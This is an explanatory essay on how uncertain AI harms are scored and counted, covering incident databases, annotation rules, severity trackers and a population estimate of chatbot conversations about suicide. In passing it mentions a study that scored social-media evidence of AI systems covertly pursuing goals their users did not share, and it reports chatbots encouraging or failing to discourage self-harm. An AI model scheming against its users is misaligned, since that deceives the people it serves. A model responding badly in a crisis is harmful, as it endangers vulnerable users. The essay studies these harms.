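# Scoring Uncertain AI Harms at Their Lower Bound: Caution or Understatement, and Who Benefits

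## What "conservative" means when a harm is uncertain

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems sometimes harm the people who use them or the people they make decisions about. Researchers collect these incidents in public databases, developers test new systems for dangerous abilities, and lawmakers attach duties to harms above a certain size. Each of these tasks requires estimating or ranking how bad a harm was or could be, but the evidence often supports a wide range of answers. Many assessors then record only the harm they can firmly establish and call that conservative.

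Three assessors can read the same evidence, record very different numbers, and each call their choice conservative. Suppose a city uses an AI system to screen applications for housing benefit, and a fault makes the system reject some people who qualify. The fault affected 1,000 applications. Ten people have appealed and won, but the city kept so few of the files that nobody can rule out that all 1,000 were wrongly rejected. A caseworker who knows the system guesses that about 100 were. An auditor records 10 because she can identify each person. A statistician records 100 because he does not want to err in either direction. A safety officer records 1,000 because she would rather prepare for too many victims than too few.

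### Conservative about which claim

They can all be right because an estimate is conservative only relative to a claim. If a newspaper wants to print that the fault harmed at least a certain number of people, the auditor's 10 is the careful figure, since later discoveries are unlikely to lower it. If the mayor wants to assure the council that the fault harmed no more than a certain number, 1,000 is the careful figure and 10 is the least careful. Recording a low figure therefore guards against overstating the harm but not against overstating safety. The statistician's 100 is cautious in a weaker sense, because if the true number is anywhere from 10 to 1,000, he is wrong by a factor of ten at most, while either of his colleagues could be wrong by a factor of 100.

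Specialists use "conservative" for both high and low estimates, sometimes within one institution. The glossary of the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which advises the European Union on contaminants in food, defines a *conservative assumption* as an estimate that errs on the side of caution or gives a worst case. Yet its entry for *lower bound estimate* applies "conservative" to a calculation that counts every undetected amount as zero and so gives the lowest possible exposure. Chemists, at least on paper, use the word only for high estimates. The International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry (IUPAC) defines a *conservative assessment of risk* as one that assumes the worst case and yields the highest value for risk.

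In climate science, by contrast, being "conservative" has tended to mean holding back from predicting dire outcomes. Brysse and colleagues (2013), in *Climate change prediction*, argued that major assessments had under-predicted at least some key features of global warming because scientists leaned toward the less alarming figure, a tendency they called "erring on the side of least drama". A writer at RealClimate (2019), a blog by climate scientists, found the thesis unconvincing and remarked that the paper included the same familiar caveats it criticized. Settling that dispute requires comparing old predictions with later measurements, but both sides used "conservative" in the same sense.

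Incident handling shows the same split. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) used a language model to read social media posts and score, from 0 to 9, how strong the evidence was that an AI system had covertly pursued goals its users did not share. The model's instructions included: "Be conservative. When uncertain between two scores, choose the lower one." PagerDuty, a company that sells software for responding to computer failures, gives engineers the opposite rule in its *Severity Levels*. Anyone unsure between two levels should treat the incident as the higher one and leave the argument for the review afterwards. The rules differ because the researchers wanted to be able to defend the claim that an incident was real, while an engineer in the middle of a failure needs to avoid sending too small a response.

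Company accounts are an everyday example. ACCA, a professional body for accountants, quotes an older international definition of prudence, under which caution should ensure that "assets and income are not overstated and liabilities or expenses are not understated". In practice, this often means recording likely losses earlier than likely gains. A firm records the cost of a lawsuit it expects to lose right away, but waits for the money before recording a win. Prudent accountants keep assets low and liabilities high so that the company is in at least as good a condition as its accounts show. A harm the company has caused belongs with the liabilities, so an assessor who cites accounting to justify recording that harm at its minimum is applying the rule for assets to a liability.

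Accountants disagree about how conservative accounts should be. IFRS Foundation's *Prudence*, a staff paper for the board that sets international accounting standards, describes a draft framework that allowed some rules to treat losses and gains differently but did not make this a general requirement. A related IFRS Foundation paper notes that misstatement can lead to overstated income in later periods. For example, a shop that values its stock too low this year will show an inflated profit when it sells that stock next year. Chartered Accountants Ireland distinguishes recognising bad news early, which investors often find useful, from systematically understating what a company is worth.

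*Conservative Uncertainty Propagation in Environmental Risk Assessments* (1995) uses a stricter definition of "conservative", under which the estimated risk must not be systematically lower than the actual impact and the assessor must not understate the uncertainty around it. None of the three assessors is conservative by this definition, because each gives a single number (10, 100 or 1,000) without showing how wide the range is.

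### The terms

A severity score is a rank or number for how bad a harm was or could be. Many scores are only ranks. Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025), in *AI Harmonics*, give the example of annotators who agree that financial loss is worse than minor inconvenience and bodily harm worse than either, but not on how much worse. Rounding down by one rank can therefore be a small change or a large one. On an older scale in AI Incident Database's *CSETv0*, written by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, "severe" covers incidents that killed or gravely injured a small number of people, or nearly did, while "moderate" covers injuries without deaths. Rounding down from "severe" to "moderate" can therefore record a fatal incident as one in which nobody died.

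A lower bound is the smallest value of a harm that the evidence allows. It may be a recorded minimum, like the ten successful appeals, or the low end of an uncertainty interval, which depends on judgement. Giving What We Can's *Making practical estimates in cases of large uncertainty* points out that one author may use "lower bound" to mean a value that the truth has a 90% chance of exceeding, while another may mean something stricter.

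A point estimate is the single value that an assessor judges most representative of the evidence, and it also leaves room for choice. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes uncertain harm totals with a log-normal distribution, a curve with a long tail toward high values. The analyst picks a median and an uncertainty factor *u*, and the central 95% interval runs from the median divided by *u* to the median multiplied by *u*. A median of 100 and a *u* of 10 reproduce the housing case, with an interval from 10 to 1,000. That curve peaks at about 25 people, and its mean is about 200. An assessor who reports "the estimate" without saying which kind it is has still chosen among the peak, median and mean, and that choice can change the answer eightfold. The lower bound also depends on how it is defined, since the total has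 a 90% chance of exceeding 22 but the 95% interval starts at 10.

Recording an uncertain harm at or near its lower bound, or as absent, is downward resolution. Upward resolution means recording it at or near its upper bound, or acting as if it were present. Each invites its own kind of mistake:

- A false positive is concluding that there is a harm, or a serious one, when there is not. The safety officer makes this mistake if the fault really harmed 20 people.
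- A false negative is concluding that there is no harm, or only a slight one, when it is real or serious. The auditor makes this mistake if the true number is 800.

Raising or lowering the recorded figure makes one mistake less likely and the other more likely. Only better evidence, such as the missing files, makes both less likely.

A default is the assumption an assessor must use when data are missing, and it can affect the result more than the data do. Suppose a laboratory finds 5 micrograms of a contaminant per kilogram in each of ten food samples and nothing in 90 others, using equipment that cannot detect less than 2. Counting the undetected amounts as zero gives an average of 0.5. EFSA's *upper bound estimate* sets them all at the detection limit, which gives an average of 2.3. Toxicologists often choose defaults that protect the exposed person, and the US National Academies describe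 this kind of conservatism as favouring overestimation in response to uncertainty.

These choices reflect two different rules. An evidentiary standard counts a harm only once the evidence for it passes a set level. A precautionary standard allows protective action before anyone has established the harm. An organisation can follow both at once. For example, the city could record ten confirmed cases and still write to all 1,000 applicants. The standards conflict when the recorded figure alone decides whether anyone acts, as happens at a threshold, a level of measured harm or capability at which a duty or safeguard begins. If the city must reopen its files once a fault has harmed 50 people, the auditor's record of ten cases would not require it to do so.

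### Four practices that look alike

Assessors who say that they score conservatively may be doing any of four things, and the differences matter more than the shared label.

One conservative approach is to report a lower bound and label it as one, so readers know that the true figure may be higher. The United Nations does this when it counts civilian deaths in Ukraine. The UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine's *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict* (2026) reports that "at least 372" civilians were killed in October 2026. The mission's July statement, *Civilian Casualties Soar in Ukraine in the First Half of 2026* (2026), put the deaths it had verified since February 2022 at "at least 16,431". In January, according to The Moscow Times' *Ukraine Civilian Deaths in 2025 Highest Since 2022, UN Says* (2026), UN officials called the actual harm "likely considerably higher" because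 many cases are impossible to verify.

Treating the lower bound as the best estimate is a different practice, and it can start when a writer omits the words that mark a figure as a minimum. A UN News article carried by Global Issues' *Ukraine* (2026) repeats the October figure as 372 killed and says that "almost 18,000 civilians have been killed" since the invasion. The article falsifies nothing, but a reader could take a minimum for a total. Adding such figures together increases the understatement. Fifty faults like the one in the housing office, each entered as 10 people, sum to 500, but the expected total is about 10,000 if the log-normal curve is right.

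An assessor may also record missing evidence as zero. If nobody has asked whether any of the rejected applicants lost their homes, an entry of "evictions: 0" presents a gap in the inquiry as a finding. Mengesha and colleagues list this among the basic problems with raw incident counts. In the AI Incident Database scheme, annotators mark the field for lives lost "false" if there is no evidence that anyone died, and the published totals show 92 incidents marked "false" and eight marked "true". Most of those 92 entries may well be correct, but a reader cannot tell from the label whether anybody checked. In *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026) interpret the zeros in another set of incident scores more carefully, as the absence of positive recorded severity.

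An omission is easier to correct when it is disclosed. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change left the full effects of changing ice-sheet flow out of its sea-level projections because the published literature gave no basis for including them. The panel disclosed this, estimated that faster flow might add 0.1 to 0.2 metres to the upper ranges, and warned that it could not exclude larger values (passage reproduced by RealClimate, 2007).

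The remaining practice is to give no score. Mengesha and colleagues call this principled abstention, and prescribe it when experts cannot agree or when their plausible range spans a factor of more than 100. The housing case is exactly at that threshold. The older database scheme also has an "unclear/unknown" severity level, which annotators used for 16 incidents. Abstaining accurately reflects the evidence, but an unscored incident drops out of any ranking or average, and a busy reader may assume it was harmless. A partial remedy is to rate the evidence separately from the harm. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes a tool that gives each incident a confidence rating alongside its severity scores, so that thin evidence need not lower the severity scores themselves.

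### Where the error goes

A report that is cautious on behalf of one group of readers can fail to warn another. Companies listed in the United States must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, compared 1,901 AI incidents with the filings of the companies involved. In half of the cases, the company did not disclose that type of risk either before the incident or in its next filing. That share depends on how finely the risks are sorted, but 26% would remain undisclosed even if any mention of an AI harm counted as a match. Companies had disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, but for only 2% of harms to such things as democratic processes and the information people rely on. These omissions concern which harms a company mentions at all, so they don't directly measure low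 scoring, but they do show that a document can satisfy a demanding disclosure rule and still tell the people harmed very little.

The housing office faces a similar choice of whom to protect. If the safety officer's 1,000 is too high, the city spends money reopening sound decisions. If the auditor's 10 is too low, families who qualified for help go without it and never learn that they qualified. Her entry will still look careful, because every case in it is real. When does scoring low protect against error, rather than just shift the consequences to someone else?

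## How AI incidents are scored when evidence is missing

*Incident 1* in the AI Incident Database, a public archive of harms involving AI, now consists of fourteen reports about unsuitable videos on YouTube Kids, Google's video app for children. In 2015 a petition on change.org asked Google to withdraw the app because parents were finding profanity, sexual material and drug references in it. Reporters kept finding unsuitable videos for another three years. The BBC described thousands that looked like popular cartoons but contained disturbing scenes, and Business Insider reported on an imitation *Paw Patrol* episode called "Babies Pretend to Die Suicide". Researchers have since classified the incident under several schemes, each of which needed a rule for whatever the reports left out.

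### Easy entry, careful wording

*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system played a part. One source is enough if it supports the essential facts, and the harm can be as minor as an unjustified account suspension. A near harm counts if something outside the AI system prevented the harm. For example, a robot that behaves dangerously until a worker cuts the power qualifies, but one that detects its own fault and shuts down usually does not.

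Editors decide whether AI played a part by asking whether the same harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system (a but-for test). AI played a part in the YouTube Kids case because the app's filter let harmful videos through and its recommendations showed some of them to children. If a company leaks staff data from an AI project through ordinary access controls, the leak doesn't count because no AI caused it.

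Passing this test does not settle who was to blame. Atherton and McGregor tell editors not to overstate causality. The system need not be the only cause, and an entry does not mean that anyone broke the law or that the software was defective. Editors put "reportedly" or "allegedly" in a title while the facts are in dispute, and they keep calling the wrongdoing alleged if a company settles without admitting it. Once a court or regulator formally finds a violation, editors can state the finding directly.

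Editors therefore keep the size of an alleged harm separate from the strength of the evidence for it, and uncertainty affects an entry's wording much more than its chance of being included. For example, an editor could write that the housing-benefit fault reportedly affected 1,000 applications and that ten people had won appeals, without choosing between the two numbers.

One entry rule requires each incident to be a specific event, which keeps out some well-supported harms. Suppose a statistical study finds that a hiring tool rejects women more often than equally qualified men, but identifies no particular employer, applicant or decision. Editors would normally file it as an "issue", the database's label for a hazard or concern without a qualifying event. The incident count can therefore include one person's suspended account but omit a well-supported harm to thousands of people. An archive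 of events has to link each report to an event, but anyone who counts its incidents should know about the rule.

Atherton and McGregor also warn researchers that a country or industry with no entries may still have had incidents. They expect the archive to contain too many cases from wealthy countries and the English-language press, and too few harms that happen inside private organisations or through routine administration. They advise against using incident counts as safety rates. Mengesha and colleagues note that such counts depend on how often people report harm and how widely they use AI, as well as how often it harms them.

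### Counting only the "yes" answers

Prose descriptions are hard to count, so researchers turn them into answers to fixed questions. Between June 2022 and June 2024, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) did this for nearly 300 incidents in the database. Two annotators classified each incident separately, and colleagues then reviewed their answers.

*Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) sets out the four elements of CSET's definition of AI harm: an entity, such as a person or a company; harm to that entity, or a reasonable likelihood of it; an AI system; and a direct link between the harm and the system's behaviour. A 2017 crash in Delhi, in which a driverless metro train hit a wall, does not meet the definition because staff had not set the brakes after maintenance. The 2018 crash in which a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian in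 Arizona meets it because the car's software had difficulty recognising jaywalkers as pedestrians.

The rule on discrimination is especially strict. Under the field definitions in the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-3*, annotators answer "yes" only if there is "clear evidence" that someone was treated differently because of race, sex or another protected characteristic. They enter "unsure" if accounts conflict, and they may not infer discrimination from expectation alone. For example, an annotator may expect a hiring tool trained on a company's mostly male past recruits to disadvantage women, but she cannot enter "yes" until someone has documented that it did. Similarly, annotators answer "maybe" to the question about causation if the link between the technology and the harm is unclear.

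Other fields allow more inference. Annotators may record a type of input data that doesn't appear in any report, as long as it probably contributed to the harm. A victim counts as identifiable if someone could in principle find out who it was, even if nobody has. CSET let annotators infer what data a system used but not whether it discriminated. That is defensible because a false accusation of discrimination does more damage than a wrong guess that a system processed text.

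CSET also had a practical reason for caution, because its annotators disagreed more often about intangible harm than about tangible harm. Hoffmann and Frase define intangible harm as harm that others cannot observe directly, unlike tangible harm such as a broken arm or lost income. In one incident, a Scottish football club's automatic camera kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball. Some people would call that an inconvenience for the fans, while others might say the fans or the referee suffered emotional distress.

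Hoffmann and Frase use a child watching a violent YouTube video as another example. An observer might see the child cry but could not see the harm itself, which might also occur without tears or an observer and would be very hard to verify afterwards. Incident 1 was similar, and CSET answered "yes" to a question about intangible harms of special interest. Those harms are detrimental content, differential treatment and violations of rights or democratic norms, but not psychological harm. The answer also covers the risk of harm, because the reports often lacked the detail to separate intangible harms that had happened from those that might have. CSET's "yes" therefore does not establish that the videos hurt any child. It also does not rate severity, which Hoffmann and Frase left to a future version.

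"Maybe" and "unsure" are honest answers when evidence is thin, but they are easy to lose when somebody counts the results, and there can be many of them. For an older set of CSET annotations, annotators judged whether each of 100 incidents had caused harm or was a near miss. According to the AI Incident Database, they chose "harm caused" for 41 incidents, "near miss" for 15 and "unclear/unknown" for the other 44.

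Suppose that 41 of 100 AI incidents are known to have caused harm, 15 are known to have caused none, and 44 are unclear. An analyst can correctly report that at least 41% caused harm. If she writes that 41% did, she treats all the unclear cases as harmless, although the true share could be anywhere from 41% to 85%. Dropping the unclear cases would give 73% (41 of 56), but this assumes that they resemble the rest.

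CSET's four-part definition makes such losses more likely, because one unresolved element is enough to keep an incident from clearly qualifying. If news reports settled each element in 90% of the incidents that truly qualify, and the gaps were independent, they would settle all four elements in only about 66% of those incidents.

The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* give counts for all annotated incidents and for those that meet CSET's definition. The definition does not affect every kind of incident equally:

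| Category | All annotated incidents | Incidents meeting CSET's definition |
|---|---|---|
| Differential treatment by race | 43 | 37 |
| Differential treatment by sex | 21 | 18 |
| Differential treatment by sexual orientation or gender identity | 11 | 7 |
| Law enforcement | 16 | 14 |
| Transportation and storage | 28 | 21 |
| Health and social work | 15 | 7 |
| Education | 15 | 6 |

The strict count leaves out 14% of the incidents involving race and 60% of those in education. Education and law enforcement have almost the same number of incidents on the full list, but law enforcement has more than twice as many on the strict list. Some of the missing cases surely belong outside the count because they involved no AI system or the system had nothing to do with the harm. Others may be missing only because the reports left a question open. The charts do not separate the two groups, so readers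 cannot use them to work out how many real harms the strict count omits.

Later research can also settle unclear cases by assumption. In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, Hoffmann (2025) sorted incidents partly by whether anyone had intended the harm. Outsiders seldom know how a company made its decisions, so she treated borderline cases as unintentional unless there was evidence of intent. She discloses this assumption, and it concerns intent rather than severity, but cases with missing evidence again get the milder label. CSET has since stopped annotating, so its "maybe" answers are likely to remain unchanged unless someone else reopens them.

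### How silence becomes "negligible"

The severity scores that CSET postponed now come from the AI Incident Tracker at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The company Arcola AI runs the database's reports through a language model to classify incidents, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* gives the total so far as 1,600. The scale in the initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* has 13 categories of harm, each with five levels from "negligible" to "catastrophic". Ten come from CSET's work. The other three are psychological harm, child sexual exploitation and abuse, and epistemic harm, which broadly means damage to people's ability to know what is true.

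The "negligible" level includes incidents with no reported harm of that type, so it covers both harms that somebody investigated and found trivial and harms that no reporter mentioned.

The scoring process makes it hard to recover what a report leaves out. The tool, as Mylius described it in April 2025, uses a language model twice for each incident. The model first summarises the reports and lists the harms they mention, then rates the severity of those harms from the structured list alone. Mylius withheld the original reports from the second step because their commentary had contributed to misclassifications. This should make the ratings less sensitive to dramatic writing, but a harm missing from the list has little chance of receiving a high score.

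Suppose that another video app shows violent cartoons to 50 children, and consider three versions of the news story:

- A psychologist examines all 50 children and finds no distress. The score for psychological harm is "negligible".
- The reporter describes the cartoons in detail but never asks how the children are. The model lists the violent content and no psychological harm, so the score is again "negligible".
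- The reporter calls a few parents and learns that five children have needed treatment. The model lists psychological harm, and the score rises.

The children in the second story may be in the same condition as those in the third, and the only difference is that one reporter asked about them and the other didn't. Anyone who sees only the scores would group the second story with the first, although only the first contains evidence that the children were well.

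How psychological harm in real incidents is recorded has also depended on the scheme. CSET's first scheme recorded it in 18 of 100 incidents, but the second had no category for it, and it wasn't among the tracker's original ten categories. Giudici and colleagues analysed a June 2026 version of the tracker's data that still used those ten. In that version, Incident 1 scores 3 for directly causing malicious-content harm and 1 for direct physical harm, but has no score for the videos' psychological effects on children. Adding a category for psychological harm was an improvement, because the tracker can now record such harm when somebody reports it. But where reports don't mention it, the tracker now records "negligible" instead of leaving a blank.

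In the June data, 1,166 of 1,498 incidents (78%) scored 1 for direct financial harm. Many of those scores must be right, since many AI incidents cause no financial loss. But readers can't tell from a score of 1 whether a reporter asked about losses, so they can't determine how many of the 1,166 incidents caused losses that went unreported.

The tracker also rates some harm that is not explicitly reported. For each type of harm, the June data contain separate ratings for direct, indirect and inferred severity. Giudici and colleagues summarise each set of ratings with an index that rises as more incidents receive high scores. For financial harm, the index is 0.306 for direct ratings and 0.368 for inferred ones, so the inferred ratings capture some of the harm that the direct ratings leave out. They add almost nothing for environmental harm, where the two values are 0.2499 and 0.2501.

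Environmental harm also illustrates a problem that more thorough reporters could not fix. The tracker rates one incident at a time, so by its own description it misses diffuse harms that build up across many events, such as job losses. Hoffmann names others that rarely appear as single incidents, including AI's energy consumption and the effect on education of relying too much on AI. An earlier version of the tracker, described in MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Severity*, had only one incident with a score above negligible for direct environmental damage. That count covers only damage rated in individual incidents, so it doesn't show that AI hardly affects the environment.

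Anyone who downloads the data can partly correct for missing evidence, because the June version includes a confidence rating and notes on missing information for each incident. Giudici and colleagues did not use either in their severity calculations. A separate level for "not reported" would also make the gap visible in the scores. CSET's first severity scale had a similar level, "unclear/unknown", but the tracker's five-level scale has no such level.

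### Whether the raters lean low as well

A rule can produce low scores even if everyone applies it fairly, but the people and models doing the rating might also tend to give low scores. The tracker's first validation study gives some evidence on whether they do. For MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research each classified ten incidents from the raw reports, then discussed their differences and agreed on a joint answer for every rating. The researchers compared eight language models, including the one the tracker was using at the time, with those joint answers.

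The reviewers often differed before they talked. Their severity ratings had a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.31, a level of agreement researchers conventionally call "fair". A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The measure squares the distance between each pair of ratings, so a 1 against a 4 counts nine times as much as a 1 against a 2. It then divides the total by the total expected if each reviewer's scores had been assigned at random, and subtracts the result from 1.

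Two reviewers can agree on most items and still have a low kappa. Suppose each gives a 1 to 90 items out of 100 and a 3 to the other ten, but only four items get a 3 from both. They agree on 88 items and disagree on 12. Chance alone would produce 18 disagreements, so their kappa is 1 − 12/18, or about 0.33. When most scores are at the bottom of the scale, as the tracker's direct financial scores are, agreement on them raises kappa little because chance would produce most of it. Kappa then depends heavily on the few cases in which a reviewer sees a more serious harm.

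The kappa of 0.31 is based on only 100 ratings, ten for each incident, so a larger study could easily produce a different value. The result still suggests that careful people can read the same articles and disagree about how bad the harm was. It cannot show whether they scored too low, because kappa measures only how much the two reviewers agreed with each other.

Several models matched the joint answers on severity better than the reviewers had matched each other. Matching the joint answers is slightly easier, since discussion can remove one person's slips. The study also checked whether each model repeated its ratings over three runs. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most consistent, averaging 94% across all the classifications, but a model that always scores too low would also do well on that check.

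The only evidence about the direction of errors comes from a different task, in which models sorted incidents into the risk levels of the European Union's AI Act. These levels run from minimal to unacceptable and determine how strictly the law regulates a system, so they do not measure how much harm an incident caused. The models did poorly, and with the original instructions four of the eight agreed with the reviewers' joint answers less than chance would predict. Across all the models and instructions tested, 43% of the errors put the risk level too high and 57% put it too low.

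The MIT AI Risk Initiative rightly does not see a strong directional bias in this split. With 100 independent errors and no bias, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in five. The errors were also not independent, because every model worked on the same ten incidents, and one confusing case could have caused several models to err in the same direction. Earlier spot checks by Mylius suggested that the tool's severity rating differed from a human's by one or two points for about 20% of incidents, but he did not say whether the tool's ratings were usually higher or lower.

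The study also did not test the rule about missing reports, because the reviewers were told to use only the raw reports and ignore anything else they knew about an incident. If an article never mentioned a child's distress, both reviewers and all eight models could agree on "negligible" and all be wrong. The lowering of scores documented so far comes from the rule about missing reports. No one has shown that human or model raters lower scores further.

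## How lower bounds are used to estimate harm across populations

A gap in a news report can lower the score of one incident. If researchers add up incidents to learn how common a harm is, the total leaves out any case that nobody reported. To estimate harm across a population, they need to know how many people were exposed to it as well as how many cases reached the news.

Mengesha and colleagues tried to do this for chatbots that respond badly to people in crisis. They asked in how many conversations a year US users seek support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm and the chatbot encourages those thoughts or fails to discourage them. They then compared 2024 with 2025.

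### What the databases recorded

The estimate started with recorded cases. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that gathers news about AI incidents. A search of it found eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025, but many were duplicates or general articles about chatbots and mental health. Removing those left one case of harm for 2024 and four for 2025, all of them suicides, murder-suicides or acts of self-harm.

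The AI Incident Database gave a very different result, with a count of two for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. Almost all the increase came from two general entries. One was about an OpenAI statement on how many users show signs of suicidal thinking, and the other was about chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote self-harm and other dangers.

Mengesha and colleagues treat database counts as a hard lower bound because the true harm cannot be smaller than what people have recorded. This holds only if every record is a real case of the harm. A user who shows signs of suicidal thinking may have received a good answer, so 10,014 is not a minimum in the way that four is. Mengesha and colleagues also argue that under-reporting is so widespread that even a database with some overcounting probably gives a reasonable minimum for most harms. That is plausible, but the minimum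 then depends on a judgement about how much harm goes unreported, as well as on the records.

Under-reporting can be severe because a case must get through six steps to enter a database. Somebody must detect the harm, recognise that AI played a part, record it and pass the record to someone who reports it. The people who run the database must then find the report and decide that it fits their definition. If half the remaining cases were lost at each step, fewer than 2% would reach the database. A harmful private conversation with a chatbot is unlikely even to be detected unless somebody is hurt.

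Records for recent years are also less complete than those for older ones. According to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), a California court had combined several mental health cases involving ChatGPT, and the plaintiffs' lawyers planned to file more. Lawsuits contain allegations, not findings, but they often bring older events into the news, so a later search for 2025 could find more than four.

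### From four cases to four million conversations

Mengesha and colleagues sort estimation methods into four tiers by the strength of the evidence. In Tier 1, the analyst reads the number directly from an authoritative source. In Tier 2, the analyst combines partial sources, and in Tier 3, the analyst asks experts for a plausible range. In Tier 4, the analyst gives no number, which is the principled abstention described earlier. When a conclusion depends on estimates of both harm and exposure, it is only as strong as the weaker estimate.

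Self-driving car crashes are an example of harm with Tier 1 evidence. US companies must report certain crashes to the road safety regulator, which recorded 537 relevant crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. Miles driven rose faster, from about 57 million to 187 million, so the crash rate fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles. Because the law requires reports, the recorded count is also a good estimate of the total.

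Chatbot companies have no similar duty to report bad answers, so Mengesha and colleagues used Tier 2 methods:

1. They began with ChatGPT's weekly users worldwide, who numbered 140 million in January 2024 and about 850 million in December 2025.
2. They assumed that 18% of these users were in the United States, and used ChatGPT's share of web traffic to add users of other chatbots. This gave about 34 million weekly US users at the start of the period and 243 million at the end.
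3. They assumed that 0.15% of these users had a relevant conversation each week, or about 51,000 people at the start and 365,000 at the end. Over each full year, this came to roughly 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
4. They multiplied each month's conversations by the share of responses that fell short of OpenAI's standard. They put this share at 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

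| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm count in the OECD monitor after clean-up | 1 | 4 | × 4 |
| Estimated US conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Estimated conversations with an undesired response | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Share with an undesired response | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

The OECD monitor's cases are deaths and injuries, while the estimates count conversations, so the table does not show that the monitor missed all but one in a million cases in 2025. Most people who receive a poor answer do not hurt themselves, and someone who does may have exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot over many conversations. To measure the undercount, researchers would need an estimate of the deaths and injuries to which chatbots contributed, which Mengesha and colleagues did not attempt. The death counts for Hurricane Maria are easier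 to compare because the official figure and the later estimates both counted deaths.

The OECD count therefore has almost no effect on the result. In the classification method, the recorded count acts as a floor, cutting off any part of the estimated range below it. With an estimate of 4 million and an uncertainty factor of two, the central 95% interval runs from 2 million to 8 million, so a floor of four removes nothing. Even a floor of 10,014 would make no practical difference, but one of 3 million would. Mengesha and colleagues expect floors to become more useful as reporting improves. Their method uses a lower bound to rule out values that are too small, not to replace the estimate.

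### Checking the 0.15%

The percentage in the third step comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), and is the estimated share of users active in a given week who have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI also estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent. Neither number is a share of conversations or a measure of how often ChatGPT responded badly.

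Estimating the number of conversations from the number of users gives too low a figure when someone has three such conversations in a week but counts once, and too high a figure when a single conversation continues for three weeks, since that person may count three times. The 0.15% also covers only people who show explicit signs of planning or intent, so it leaves out those who mention self-harm less directly, although the question was meant to include them.

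OpenAI called the figure an initial estimate that might change materially as its methods improved. Its February 2026 update put weekly users above 900 million but gave no new percentage. If the rate stayed at 0.15%, that would be about 1.35 million people a week. A count of single conversations would still miss some of the people at risk. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) explains that some risks emerge only across separate conversations, each of which may look harmless on its own.

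A single percentage for all users also hides differences between groups. Most of the widely reported suicides involve teenagers, but the calculation treats every user alike. OpenAI had released its first report on teenagers' use by October 2026, according to *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026). That report came too late for Mengesha and colleagues to use.

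The fourth step has a more serious problem, because the shares of undesired responses come from tests on especially difficult conversations that OpenAI chose as likely to produce bad answers. The company warned that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. If ChatGPT fails less often in ordinary conversations, the estimates of 2.4 million and 4 million are too high, perhaps by a lot. Whether a response is undesired is also partly a matter of opinion, since the clinicians who rated responses for OpenAI agreed only 71% to 77% of the time.

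The trend may be more reliable than the totals. If the true failure rate were a tenth of the test rate in both years, the totals would fall to 240,000 and 400,000, but the second would still be 1.7 times the first. OpenAI's data give some support for assuming that the tests track ordinary use. On its test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, the October 2025 model failed 9% of the time and the previous version 23%, a 61% reduction. The company estimated a 65% reduction in actual use.

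The improvement over still older models is less certain. Clinicians found 52% fewer undesired answers from the October model than from GPT-4o, an earlier default model, but the calculation assumes the share fell by 87%, from 60% to 8%. If the share had instead fallen by 52%, to 29%, and stayed there from August, the total for 2025 would be a little over 5 million instead of 4 million, and harm per conversation would have fallen by somewhat more than a quarter instead of nearly half.

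### Less harm per conversation, more harm in total

Mengesha and colleagues classify the trend as "mitigating", which means exposure is rising while harm per exposure falls. Undesired responses grew by a factor of about 1.7 and relevant conversations by a factor of about 3, so harm per conversation fell to 1.7/3, or about 0.57, of its earlier level. They print the division upside down, as 3/1.7, but their answer of 0.55 is close to the correct one, and the mistake doesn't affect the classification.

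Someone who looked only at the number of harmful responses would conclude that chatbots had become more dangerous, but the rate alone might lead them to conclude that the problem was shrinking. The rate matters more for a person who uses a chatbot in a crisis, but a health service needs the total because it has to help everyone affected.

Annual totals also hide changes within 2025. On the same assumptions, chatbots gave about 31,000 undesired responses a week in January 2024 and roughly 150,000 a week in July 2025. By December 2025 the number had fallen to about 29,000 a week because the assumed share had dropped to 8%. The annual total still rose because about four-fifths of the undesired responses in 2025 came before August. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect a rise and reversal within a single period.

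They also calculated how firmly the evidence supports the classification. They assigned an uncertainty factor of two to the harm estimates and 1.5 to the exposure estimates, then simulated many possible combinations. "Mitigating" received a weight of 58.6%, "escalating" (exposure and harm per exposure both rising) 9.8%, and "unclassifiable" the remaining 31.6%. These weights include an extra discount for doubt about the direction of each trend. Without it, harm per conversation fell in about 82% of the simulations.

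### When a minimum can't become an estimate

The abstention rule matters when a database seems to show a clear trend but nobody can estimate the total. One of the other cases was wrongful arrest after facial recognition software misidentified someone. The American Civil Liberties Union had documented two such arrests in 2022 and two in 2024, while the AI Incident Database count rose from six to between 15 and 71.

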